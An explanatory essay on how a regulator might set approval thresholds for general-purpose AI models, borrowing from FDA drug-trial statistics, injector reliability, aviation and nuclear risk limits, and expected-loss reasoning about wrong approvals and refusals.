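# What Level of Confidence a Regulator Should Require Before Approving a General-Purpose AI Model

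## What an approval threshold contains

An approval threshold defines what a maker must show, and with how much confidence, before a regulator allows its product on the market. Regulators of drugs, medical devices and aircraft have used such thresholds for decades. The question of where to set one for AI models is newer. It became urgent in the United States in the spring of 2026, after the AI company Anthropic revealed that its model Mythos was adept at finding weaknesses in computer networks.

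On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order on how to vet future models so that they would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June required no such proof. It left testing voluntary and disclaimed any authority for compulsory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

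"Proven safe" sounds like a standard, but nobody could apply it as it stands. The FDA itself does not prove drugs safe in any absolute sense. It approves medicines with known and sometimes severe side effects when it judges the benefit large enough. A regulator who wanted to turn Hassett's phrase into a rule would have to fill in four things:

1. The claim to be shown. Safe in what respect, for whom, in which uses and over what period?
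2. The tolerated risk. This is the highest residual risk the regulator will accept, where residual risk means the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place.
3. The confidence required, meaning how sure the evidence must make the regulator that the residual risk is at or below the tolerated risk.
4. What happens when doubt remains. The regulator might refuse, ask for more tests, allow a limited release, or let the product through.

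In the same interview, Hassett also spoke of testing Mythos "left and right" to make sure that it caused no harm to American businesses or the American government. This partly specifies the claim by naming who is to be protected. Taken literally, though, it also sets the tolerated risk at zero, and no finite amount of testing can show that the risk is zero.

Other proposals for a binding rule have similar gaps. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened advanced AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed that the government block models that do not meet "high standards of safety". Amodei is fairly specific about the claim, saying that the tests should cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. But he gives no number for the tolerated risk or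 the required confidence.

The gaps had practical effects within weeks. By July the government had caused one company to withdraw a model and another to delay one, though both models were later released. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, complained that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks FDA-style approval is a bad fit for AI but grants that the FDA at least has to base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

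### The rule in one line

Three of the four parts fit into a short formula. Write R for the residual risk, r* for the tolerated risk and c for the confidence required. The regulator approves if

Pr(R ≤ r*) ≥ c

that is, if the probability that the residual risk is no higher than the tolerated risk is at least c. The claim to be shown sits inside the definition of R. The fourth part, what to do when the condition fails, lies outside the formula and needs a rule of its own.

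Drug regulators already write rules of this form. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft, describes a success criterion of the form Pr(d > a) > c. Here d is the size of a drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the lowest probability that would support a finding that the drug works. The first inequality is reversed from the rule above because this criterion concerns benefit rather than harm. Both rules require someone to choose two numbers, and choosing one does not determine the other.

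A tolerated risk also needs a unit of exposure and a severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. It also cites the British nuclear rule, under which a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A flight-hour and a plant-year are very different amounts of exposure, so comparing the figures alone doesn't show which rule is stricter. The nuclear rule also has two limits where the formula has one. Regulators who use two limits typically expect operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable.

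### A one-in-a-million risk and being 95% sure

People often confuse r* and c, perhaps because both are probabilities. The FDA's draft *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020) specifies them separately for injectors that people carry in case of a severe allergic reaction or an opioid overdose. It recommends a reliability of 99.999% "with a 95% level of confidence". The tolerated risk, r*, is one failed injection in 100,000. The 95% is c, the required strength of the evidence that the injector meets that target.

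A simplified injector shows how much the difference matters. Suppose the regulator tolerates one failure in a million. The design is either sound, in which case it fails once in a million uses, or it has a hidden flaw and fails once in a thousand. After studying the evidence, the regulator is 95% sure that the design is sound. "One in a million" answers the question of how often a sound injector fails. "95%" answers the question of whether this injector is a sound one. A patient who reaches for it has to reckon with both, and the chance that it fails is

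0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/20,000

which is about fifty times the tolerated risk, although the injector has passed a rule with c set at 95%.

Nearly all of that danger comes from the 5% of doubt. If the engineers improved the sound design until it failed only once in a billion uses, the patient's chance of a failure would still be about one in 20,000. If the sound design stayed the same but better evidence raised the regulator's confidence from 95% to 99.9%, that chance would fall to about one in 500,000. A very strict limit on risk therefore adds little protection when the regulator is only modestly confident that the limit is met and the bad case is much worse than the good one.

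If the hidden flaw had meant two failures in a million instead of one in a thousand, the 5% of doubt would hardly have changed the result. The formula does not limit how far R may exceed r*. Engineers can usually put some limit on the bad case for an injector. For a product that might help someone build a weapon, the lack of a limit is a serious weakness, and a regulator would have to set c with the worst plausible case in mind.

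### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A regulator can make a mistake by approving a product it should have refused, or by blocking or delaying one it should have approved. The FDA draft on drug trials covers both mistakes and notes that statisticians call the harm from either one a "loss", which a regulator can try to minimise on average.

Wrong refusals are harder to see, because the people who would have benefited rarely find out. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The commentary cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Delay does harm people, but these are an opponent's figures, and a full account would have to subtract the harm that the same caution prevented by keeping bad drugs off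 the market.

The injector target of one failure in 100,000 was itself a compromise between the two mistakes. The FDA explains that it considered one in 10,000 too many because, in its experience, such rates were associated with recalls and unacceptable numbers of injuries. It decided against asking for one in a million because that might have led to shortages or delays. Recent applications had also shown that manufacturers could reach one in 100,000.

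### How a test can mislead

A regulator sees only the results of tests on a limited sample, not the true risk or benefit. Statisticians have standard measures of how far such results can be from the true values.

The significance level is the highest probability of a false pass that a test's designers will accept. In a drug trial, a false pass means concluding that a drug works when it does nothing. The FDA puts the usual level at 2.5%, counting only mistakes in the drug's favour. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real, and trial designers conventionally aim for 80% or 90%. A trial with 90% power will miss one in ten drugs that work exactly as well as the designers assumed. With a fixed number of patients, reducing the risk of wrong approvals generally increases the risk of wrong refusals, but a larger trial can reduce both.

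A confidence interval is a range of values that researchers calculate from data, using a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, commonly 95%. If the whole interval for a product's risk lies below r*, the maker has a good argument for approval. The 95% describes the method's performance over many uses, not the probability that this one interval contains the true value, although people often read it that way. The injector's "95% level of confidence" likewise describes the test. On the standard reading, an injector that fails more often than once in 100,000 uses would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

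Calculating Pr(R ≤ r*), the probability that the risk is low enough, requires a prior probability, which is how likely that claim was before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the new data to give the posterior probability, which is how likely the claim is after the test. If the posterior probability that a drug works is 0.98, the FDA notes, the probability that it does not is 0.02, and the regulator can ask whether 2% is small enough in the case at hand.

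The prior can greatly change the share of approvals that are mistakes. Suppose 1,000 drugs each go through one trial with a 2.5% significance level and 90% power, and only 100 of them work. On average, the trials will pass 90 of the good drugs and 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones. About one pass in five is then a mistake, even though each useless drug had only a 2.5% chance of passing. If 500 of the drugs work, the same trials will pass 450 good ones and 12 or 13 useless ones, and fewer than 3% of the passes are mistakes. A regulator who quotes an error rate of 2.5% has therefore not told the public what share of approved products are bad.

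There is no agreed way to choose c, even for drugs. The FDA draft allows a company to set it so that the rate of false passes stays at the usual 2.5%, to judge the posterior probability directly, or to weigh the losses from each kind of mistake. *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics* (Yang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) calls setting these criteria the "fundamental challenge" of the new framework. Drug regulators can at least base a prior on earlier trials. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some AI risks, such as the loss of human control over a system, have no relevant historical record, so two careful people could start from very different priors and reach different verdicts on the same test results.

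### When the evidence falls short

Suppose the regulator requires 95% confidence, and the evidence supports only 80% confidence that a model is safe enough. The decision then depends on who has to prove what, and Amodei's essay gives two different rules. In one sentence, the government blocks models that do not meet high standards of safety, so this model stays off the market. A few lines later, the government has the power to block a model "if it is determined" to present unacceptable risks. If that determination also needs 95% confidence, the regulator must allow the model, because the same evidence supports only 20% confidence that its risks are unacceptable. Hassett's "proven safe" matches the first rule, which is stricter.

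A regulator has options between refusing a model and approving its release. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual cycle in risk management, in which a developer whose product carries too much risk adds safeguards, reassesses the risk, and releases the product only once the risk is acceptable. They also describe the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers should keep a safety margin between the risk they estimate and the limit. The margin is meant to cover problems such as tests that failed to reveal everything a model can do, or safeguards that users later get around. They find that developers often leave out this margin.

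### Products with no fixed list of uses

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can use for an open-ended range of tasks, including ones its developer did not foresee. The FDA can define an injector's reliability as the probability that it works as intended "under specified conditions", but nobody can specify the conditions for a model whose uses can range from drafting contracts to searching for software flaws. This makes R hard even to define, and good results on the tested uses may reveal little about the rest. What a model can do also depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, as Ziosi and colleagues note, so the risk can change after approval even if the model does not.

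No existing field has solved this problem, but drug, device and aircraft regulators have each developed a different part of the rule. Drug regulators mainly control the error rate, meaning how often a trial passes a drug that does not work. Device regulators mainly compare a new product with those already on the market, so the risk they tolerate depends largely on what patients and doctors already accept. Aircraft regulators mainly limit the probability of failure, using a strict absolute number for r*. A regulator of AI models would have to decide how much to borrow from each.

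## How drug trials limit wrong approvals

Since 1962, companies have had to show that a new drug works before selling it in the United States. Before then, a drug could reach the market without any data on effectiveness, according to Berry Consultants' *The Rumored Shift to a One-Trial Standard for FDA Substantial Evidence* (2026). The law requires "substantial evidence" but does not give a number. The numbers came from statistical convention and FDA practice, and the agency began to change them in 2026.

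### The legal test

The statute defines substantial evidence as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label describes under the label's conditions of use. The FDA's latest interpretation of that definition is in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, a non-binding draft from June 2026.

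A controlled trial separates the drug's effect from other reasons patients might seem to improve. Many illnesses improve on their own, patients often feel better on a placebo (a dummy treatment), and doctors who hope a drug works may see improvement that isn't there. FDA regulations therefore call for a comparison group, a way of assigning patients that limits bias (such as randomisation), steps to hide who received which treatment, a well-defined measure of response, and a suitable method of analysis. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) also requires the study protocol to state the trial's objectives and summarise how the researchers will analyse the results.

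Poor execution can disqualify a well-designed trial. In one of the FDA's examples, a trial measures how far patients can walk in six minutes, but the drug's effects are so noticeable that patients guess they are taking it. Those patients may then try harder.

The FDA calls substantial evidence that a drug works "necessary but not sufficient" for approval, because the drug's benefits must also outweigh its risks in the labelled use. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit, so the confidence required depends partly on the harm the drug can do. The error rates in the rest of this section cover only effectiveness. A trial large enough to prove that a drug works may still be too small or too short to show that it is safe.

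### One chance in 40, or one in 1,600

A trial's p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the drug did nothing. A trial is positive if its p-value is no higher than the significance level, usually 0.025, so a useless drug has one chance in 40 of passing. (Many papers quote the level as 0.05 because they also count the 2.5% of cases in which a useless drug looks harmful.)

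For decades the FDA generally expected two positive trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that a useless drug passes both is

1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600

or 0.000625, the overall error rate that *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (2023) gives. The same paper objects to the rule's two separate pass marks. A drug with p-values of 0.024 and 0.024 passes, while one with 0.03 and 0.0001 fails, although the second pair is the stronger evidence. The paper proposes combining the two p-values into a single measure. Edgington's method, which it uses as an illustration, goes by their sum. To keep the overall error rate at 1 in 1,600, the sum can be at most about 0.035, which would reverse both verdicts.

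The multiplication is valid only if chance alone can make a useless drug pass. Suppose a trial's design has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes any drug look effective. One trial would then pass a useless drug about 7.4% of the time. Repeating the trial with the same design would lower that only to about 5.1%, because the second trial would have the same flaw. A second trial with a different design, and its own separate 5% chance of a flaw, would lower it to about 0.5%. FDA reviewers note in the June draft that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones.

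The significance level and the power, usually 80% or 90%, together determine how many patients a trial needs. For a trial that compares average outcomes in two equal groups, the standard formula is

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, δ is the effect the designers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the bell curve. For a significance level of 0.025, z₁ is 1.96, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%.

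Suppose a drug is expected to lower blood pressure by 3 points and results vary between patients with a standard deviation of 12 points. The trial needs 252 patients in each group for 80% power and 337 for 90%. If the effect worth detecting is only 1.5 points, 90% power requires 1,345 patients in each group, because halving the effect quadruples the sample size needed.

If two trials each have 90% power, a working drug passes both only 81% of the time. Requiring both therefore rejects 19 working drugs in 100, compared with 10 for a single trial.

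### How many of the drugs that pass really work

A short formula extends the earlier example of 1,000 drugs to any prior and to more than one trial. If π is the prior probability that a candidate works, P the power and α the chance that a useless drug passes, then

share of passes that are correct = πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

If a drug must pass two trials instead of one, the chance that an effective drug passes (P) falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the chance that an ineffective one passes (α) falls from 0.025 to 0.000625. The share of approved drugs that work then rises from 80% to 99.3% if one candidate in ten works, and from 97% to 99.9% if half do.

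Requiring a second trial also rejects some working drugs, and how many depends on the share of candidates that work. Among 1,000 candidates of which 100 work, a second trial keeps out about 22 useless drugs and loses 9 working ones. If 500 work, it keeps out only about 12 useless drugs and loses 45 working ones. Whether the second trial is worthwhile in either case depends on how much harm is done by approving a useless drug and by rejecting a working one.

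Some fields have had far lower priors than one in ten. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* considered priors between 3% and 0.025% for existing medicines tried against the virus. At a prior of 3%, a positive result from a single trial with 90% power would be correct only 53% of the time. At 0.1%, it would be correct about 3% of the time, and even two positive trials would raise that to only 56%.

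Nobody can observe the prior directly. *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials* reports a survey in which respondents thought many of the intensive-care treatments being tested were unlikely to work. The paper suggests that low priors may explain why positive results in the field often fail to replicate, but adds that the accuracy of the respondents' estimates is unknown.

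### What the FDA changed in 2026

In 1997, Congress gave the FDA the option of accepting one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". The practice was already common by the time the agency made it the default. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one.

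In February 2026, the FDA formally made one adequate and well-controlled trial with confirmatory evidence the normal basis for approval. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in a medical journal article, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. Confirmatory evidence can include knowledge of how the drug works, results in a related disease, animal studies and data on similar drugs. The FDA can still demand a second trial, for instance if the drug's mechanism is vague or the first trial measures only a short-term outcome.

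The June draft fills in some of the detail. It describes two main routes to approval with a single trial:

- The company pairs its trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which the FDA generally expects to come from other controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease.
- The company runs one "highly persuasive" trial and supports it with evidence from early-phase studies. Such a trial would typically enrol a broad range of patients, measure something as serious as death or irreversible illness, and give consistent results across secondary outcomes and groups of patients.

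In the draft, the FDA also allows the significance level for a single trial to differ from 0.025. It now says the right level depends on the prior probability that the drug works. If scientists don't understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well, 0.025 may let through too many ineffective drugs. The agency may accept a looser level in some cases, taking into account how severe and rare the disease is and whether patients have other treatments. The company has to justify the level and agree on it with the FDA in advance.

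The formula for correct passes shows how far the regulator might have to lower α to keep 97% of passes correct. An α of 0.025 is enough when half the candidates work. If only one in ten works, α has to fall to about 0.0028, and if one in a hundred works, to about 0.00025, which is stricter than the old two-trial rule. The FDA's draft does not set out levels for different success rates. In a 2026 advisory, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, the law firm Arnold & Porter suggested that companies use the comment period, which ran to 22 September, to ask for examples of when the agency would want a stricter or looser level.

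The January draft on Bayesian trials puts the prior into the calculation itself. FDA statisticians want companies to write down and justify the prior before the trial starts, and to simulate how the trial would perform if the prior were wrong. They suggest that a "skeptical" prior, which builds in doubt about large effects, may suit a field where similar drugs have repeatedly failed. A prior can also include earlier results. For Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, the main analysis of the final trial formally included data from a phase 2 trial. The FDA approved Rebyota in 2022.

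Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian criterion should also have to meet the traditional 2.5% error rate, which the draft allows but does not always require. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports that the statistician Frank Harrell objects to mixing Bayesian criteria with error rates, arguing that it causes confusion and that decision-makers need the probability that the drug works. The arithmetic supports Harrell on what matters to patients, since with the same 2.5% error rate, the share of approvals that are correct can be 97% or 3%. But a company has an interest in an optimistic prior, and a fixed error rate protects the regulator from arguing about it.

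### Can one trial do the work of two?

Many objections to the February announcement concerned how it was made. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and what data supported the decision, and called it dangerous that "two guys wrote a two-page editorial" that would change how the agency reviews drugs. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, also reports that Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the FDA's drug centre, named the policy and its handling among the reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the other factors in the article reasonable and said that over half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supporting evidence, but wanted a fuller explanation than a journal article could provide.

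Prasad and Makary anticipated the charge that they were lowering standards. They accept that a second trial cuts the false-pass rate from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, but say this matters most when companies test inert substances. They add that modern developers usually know a good deal about how a drug works before a large trial begins. They also argue that requiring more trials is a poor safeguard, because even three or four can be misleading if the comparison treatment is out of date or the researchers wrote the analysis plan after seeing the data.

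That second argument is sound, as the example of the shared design flaw shows, but it supports requiring better trials, and a regulator could require two of them. The first argument depends on how much the confirmatory evidence adds. A trial with 90% power is 36 times as likely to pass a working drug as a useless one (0.9 divided by 0.025), so a pass multiplies the odds that the drug works by 36. To fully replace a second trial, the confirmatory evidence would also have to multiply those odds by 36. If a drug starts with a 10% chance of working, that evidence alone would have to raise the chance to 80%.

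Good trials of the same drug in a closely related disease might do that. Animal studies and a plausible mechanism probably would not in most cases, because companies rarely begin a large trial without them and many of those trials still fail. Prasad and Makary's best example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its effect later showed up in national death rates. Few drugs work that well, and a rule for ordinary drugs has to work for modest effects that are easy to confuse with chance.

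A single trial can also match two by meeting a stricter significance level. Berry Consultants calculate that one trial at 0.000625 would give the same protection as two at 0.025 with about 20% fewer patients. The blood-pressure drug from earlier, with its 3-point effect, bears this out:

| Requirement | Patients in total | Useless drugs that pass | Working drugs that pass | Passes that are correct if 10% of candidates work |
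|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at 0.025 | 674 | 1 in 40 | 90% | 80% |
| Two trials at 0.025 each | 1,348 | 1 in 1,600 | 81% | 99.3% |
| One trial at 0.000625 | 1,080 | 1 in 1,600 | 81% | 99.3% |

So the FDA leaders were right that one trial can provide as much evidence as two, but their article set no stricter level for it. A company that simply drops the second trial halves the number of patients and makes a useless drug 40 times as likely to pass. Past practice seems to have fallen in between. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) describes the FDA as accepting a single large trial with a p-value such as 0.005, which is stricter than the usual level but still several times looser than 1 in 1,600. The Berry statisticians point out that even a very strict single trial may cover fewer kinds of patients than two trials in different populations.

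The FDA has also changed the wording of its guidance. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* notes that in 2019 the agency said two trials "will provide more convincing evidence of effectiveness than would a single trial". The 2026 draft says only that results from independent trials "can help provide strong evidence". The 2019 sentence was correct if each trial has to meet the same level.

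Steinbrook (2026), writing for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen in *Outrage of the Month*, complained that the FDA was applying its standards inconsistently. In March the agency expanded leucovorin's approval to include a rare brain condition, based on published case reports and its own literature review. Over the previous eight months it had rejected or refused about 20 drugs for rare diseases. There may have been good reasons for each decision. But no significance level can fix inconsistency, because an error rate of 1 in 40 or 1 in 1,600 holds only if the regulator applies the same rule to every product.

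### Choosing the claim before the test

The figure of 1 in 40 also assumes that the company chose its claim before seeing the results. If a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one comes out positive at the 0.025 level is about 40%. If the company then presents that outcome as its main one, the p-value will look the same as if the company had chosen the outcome in advance, but the real error rate will be about 16 times as high. The FDA therefore asks companies to fix the main analysis in advance and to correct for testing several outcomes or doses. In a 2010 paper included in University of Washington course materials (2016), the statistician Thomas Fleming advised treating exploratory findings as hypotheses that usually need a new trial to confirm them.

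Companies can also choose among whole trials. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site, describes a study of the antidepressant gepirone, whose case for approval rested on two positive trials, although 12 short-term trials had been run. The researchers criticised this as "trial counting". A useless drug would have about a 3.5% chance, or 1 in 29, of at least two positive results in 12 independent trials, compared with 1 in 1,600 if there were only two trials. This doesn't show that gepirone is useless.

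The same discipline would matter for AI models, perhaps more than any particular confidence level. A developer can run hundreds of tests on a model, with different prompts, tools and scoring methods. If it chooses its safety claim after seeing which tests went well, nobody can say how often a dangerous model would pass. The developer would have to set the claim, the test conditions and the passing score before testing, and report every test it ran, for the claim to have a known error rate.

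An AI regulator would also have to consider who bears the burden of proof. In an ordinary drug trial, a small or careless test tends to hurt the company because it has to detect an effect, whereas a weak safety test helps an AI developer if finding nothing counts as a pass. Drug regulators face a similar problem in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. As the FDA notes in the June draft, such a finding could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. An AI regulator could guard against this problem by assuming that the model is dangerous and requiring the developer to provide evidence against that assumption. The significance level would then be the chance that a dangerous model passes.

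Such a rule rejects more safe models as the list of dangers grows. Suppose the regulator requires separate tests for 20 dangers, and a safe model has a 90% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, the model has only about a 12% chance of passing all 20. It would need about a 99.5% chance of passing each test to have a 90% chance of approval.

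## Choosing a threshold by weighing the two kinds of error

A regulator might accept rejecting many safe models if approving one dangerous model would be much worse. Once it has quantified how bad each mistake would be, it can use simple arithmetic to calculate the confidence it should require.

### The expected-loss rule

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability, after all the tests, that a product is bad, meaning that the regulator ought to refuse it. Write L_approval for the loss from approving a bad product and L_refusal for the loss from refusing a good one. Approval then has an expected loss of p × L_approval, and refusal has one of (1 − p) × L_refusal. The regulator should approve if

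p × L_approval < (1 − p) × L_refusal

which rearranges to

p < L_refusal / (L_refusal + L_approval)

The fraction on the right is the cut-off, the highest chance of a bad product that the regulator should accept. Subtracting it from 1 gives the required confidence, c = L_approval / (L_refusal + L_approval).

Refusing a good new hay fever tablet does patients little harm when several others are available, while approving one that damages the liver might be ten times as bad. The regulator should then approve the tablet only if the probability that it is bad is below 1/11, which means being about 91% sure that it is good. For a fatal cancer with no treatment, refusing a good drug might be ten times as bad as approving a bad one. The cut-off is then 10/11, so the regulator should approve the drug unless it is at least 91% sure that the drug is bad.

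Only the ratio of the losses matters, so the regulator can measure both in lives, dollars or any other unit. Any threshold also implies a ratio, so a regulator who always requires 95% confidence is acting as if a wrong approval were 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

### Different diseases, different thresholds

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used this kind of reasoning in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* to work out how strict drug trials should be. An earlier version with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), describes the model and its data in detail.

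In the model, a drug either has a fixed benefit or has only side effects. The harm to each patient from rejecting a working drug equals the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The economists calculated severity from American data for 2010. They added a disease's deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition was, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They applied the same formula to harm from medical treatment and got 0.07 for the harm per patient from approving a useless drug.

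They also counted losses during the trial. Some participants take a useless drug, and each extra participant delays a working drug for everyone else. They then looked for the trial size and significance level with the lowest total expected loss. Montazerhodjat and Lo report results for 25 diseases, including these:

| Disease | Severity | Best significance level | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
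| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The best significance level was looser than the usual 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for five. In the 2019 version, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. A conventional trial, with a 2.5% level and 90% power, would be best only for a disease that is both mild (a severity of 0.02) and rare (about 17,500 patients).

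The pancreatic cancer figure depends heavily on the assumption that half of all candidate drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that raising that share to 60% moves the best level to 51.2%. At that level a drug could pass even if its patients did very slightly worse than the comparison group. They don't report a result for a pessimistic assumption, but putting 10% into their formulas gives a best level of about 4%, not far from the FDA's usual one.

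The model also counts the whole burden of the disease as the loss from rejecting a working drug, as if the drug were a cure. But the trial is designed to detect a benefit of only an eighth of a standard deviation. If a working drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best level would again be about 4%, even if half of all candidates worked. Some other assumptions favour refusal. For example, the model assumes that every useless drug has harmful side effects, when many would be harmless.

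A loose threshold can also change which drugs companies test. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. At a significance level of 27.9%, a company that spends $50 million testing a drug it knows is useless can expect a return of $279 million. Such trials lose money only when the level is below the ratio of cost to reward, which is 5% here. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* recommends about a quarter of that ratio, or 1.25% in this example. Isakov and colleagues argue persuasively that one threshold cannot suit every disease, but a regulator who adopted a level of 27.9% would probably attract enough bad drugs to make that level too loose.

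Someone also has to decide how bad each mistake is. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patient representatives estimate the losses, perhaps with doctors, companies and others. FDA officials would still make the final decision.

### Why regulators may lean towards refusal

The rule treats a death from a bad drug and a death from a missing drug as equal losses, but officials have reasons to weigh the first more heavily. The Foundation for Economic Education's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that newspapers can name some of the people a bad drug kills, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner in 1974, said he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

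Schmidt's remark appears in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*. Both organisations campaign for less regulation, but the AIDS crisis supports their explanation. AIDS patients were well organised and knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for. After they protested at the FDA in October 1988, the agency made experimental drugs somewhat easier to get.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants someone to publish the number of lives lost during each drug review. It estimates that the nine-and-a-half-month review of misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by painkillers such as aspirin, led to 8,000 to 15,000 deaths. Publishing such estimates is a good idea, though this one is probably much too high. It assumes that nearly everyone at risk would end up taking the drug, and it leaves out the benefit of anything the reviewers might have found.

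### The beta-blocker delay

The best-known example of deadly delay involves beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload. According to Econlib, Europeans could get them for use after a heart attack from 1967, but Americans had to wait until 1976, mainly because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause cancer. In 1979, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?* that one of these drugs, practolol, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally.

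Later trials supported Wardell on the benefits of beta-blockers in general. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* lists a Norwegian trial from 1981 in which 13.3% of heart attack patients on timolol died, compared with 21.9% on a placebo. In an American trial published in 1982, 7.2% of patients died on propranolol and 9.8% on a placebo.

In the US Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974), a senator read the FDA's reasons for caution to industry witnesses. Practolol had been linked to cancer in animals, and oxprenolol was chemically similar. Two expert committees had advised against releasing either drug before further tests. Propranolol was already on sale, and patients who did not respond to it could get the other two in an emergency. Murray Weiner, a drug company executive, replied that the cancers appeared only in a peculiar strain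 of animal, that oxprenolol's own cancer studies were clean, and that the emergency route "borders on useless".

Practolol turned out to be dangerous for a different reason, which was that it could cause a syndrome that damages the eyes, skin and internal membranes. *Evolution of β-blockers* mentions the drug's later withdrawal. Wardell knew that practolol was toxic and argued that heart attack patients would gladly accept the risk. He may have been right, but the famous figure of 10,000 lives is for ideal use of a drug that did not stay on the market.

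The critics also tend to leave out propranolol. Americans could buy it from 1968, and the 1982 trial shows that it too prevented deaths after heart attacks. Part of the problem in the 1970s was therefore that doctors lacked evidence about a drug they already had, although Wardell blamed the FDA for holding up research as well. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says the agency did not approve propranolol for angina, the chest pain of heart disease, until 1978. That date is wrong, because a 1976 advertisement to American doctors for Inderal, propranolol's brand name, already lists angina as an approved use.

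The delay probably caused deaths, perhaps thousands, but the evidence doesn't establish the figure of 10,000 a year. Neither side did the full calculation. Donald Kennedy, a later FDA commissioner, defended the delay by citing the dangerous exposure that Americans had avoided, while Wardell cited the lives that the drugs could have saved. To apply the expected-loss rule, the FDA would have had to estimate the chance that the drugs caused cancer in people and how many cancers there would be, then compare the result with the number of lives they could save.

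### What each side counts for AI

Opponents of pre-approval argue that L_refusal is far larger for AI than for medicine. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a delayed drug affects people with one disease, while a delayed model could hold back the whole economy, including work such as reading medical scans, discovering drugs and finding weaknesses in computer systems. It adds that models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months, so a long review could use up most of a model's useful life. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro also worries about speed, noting that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years.

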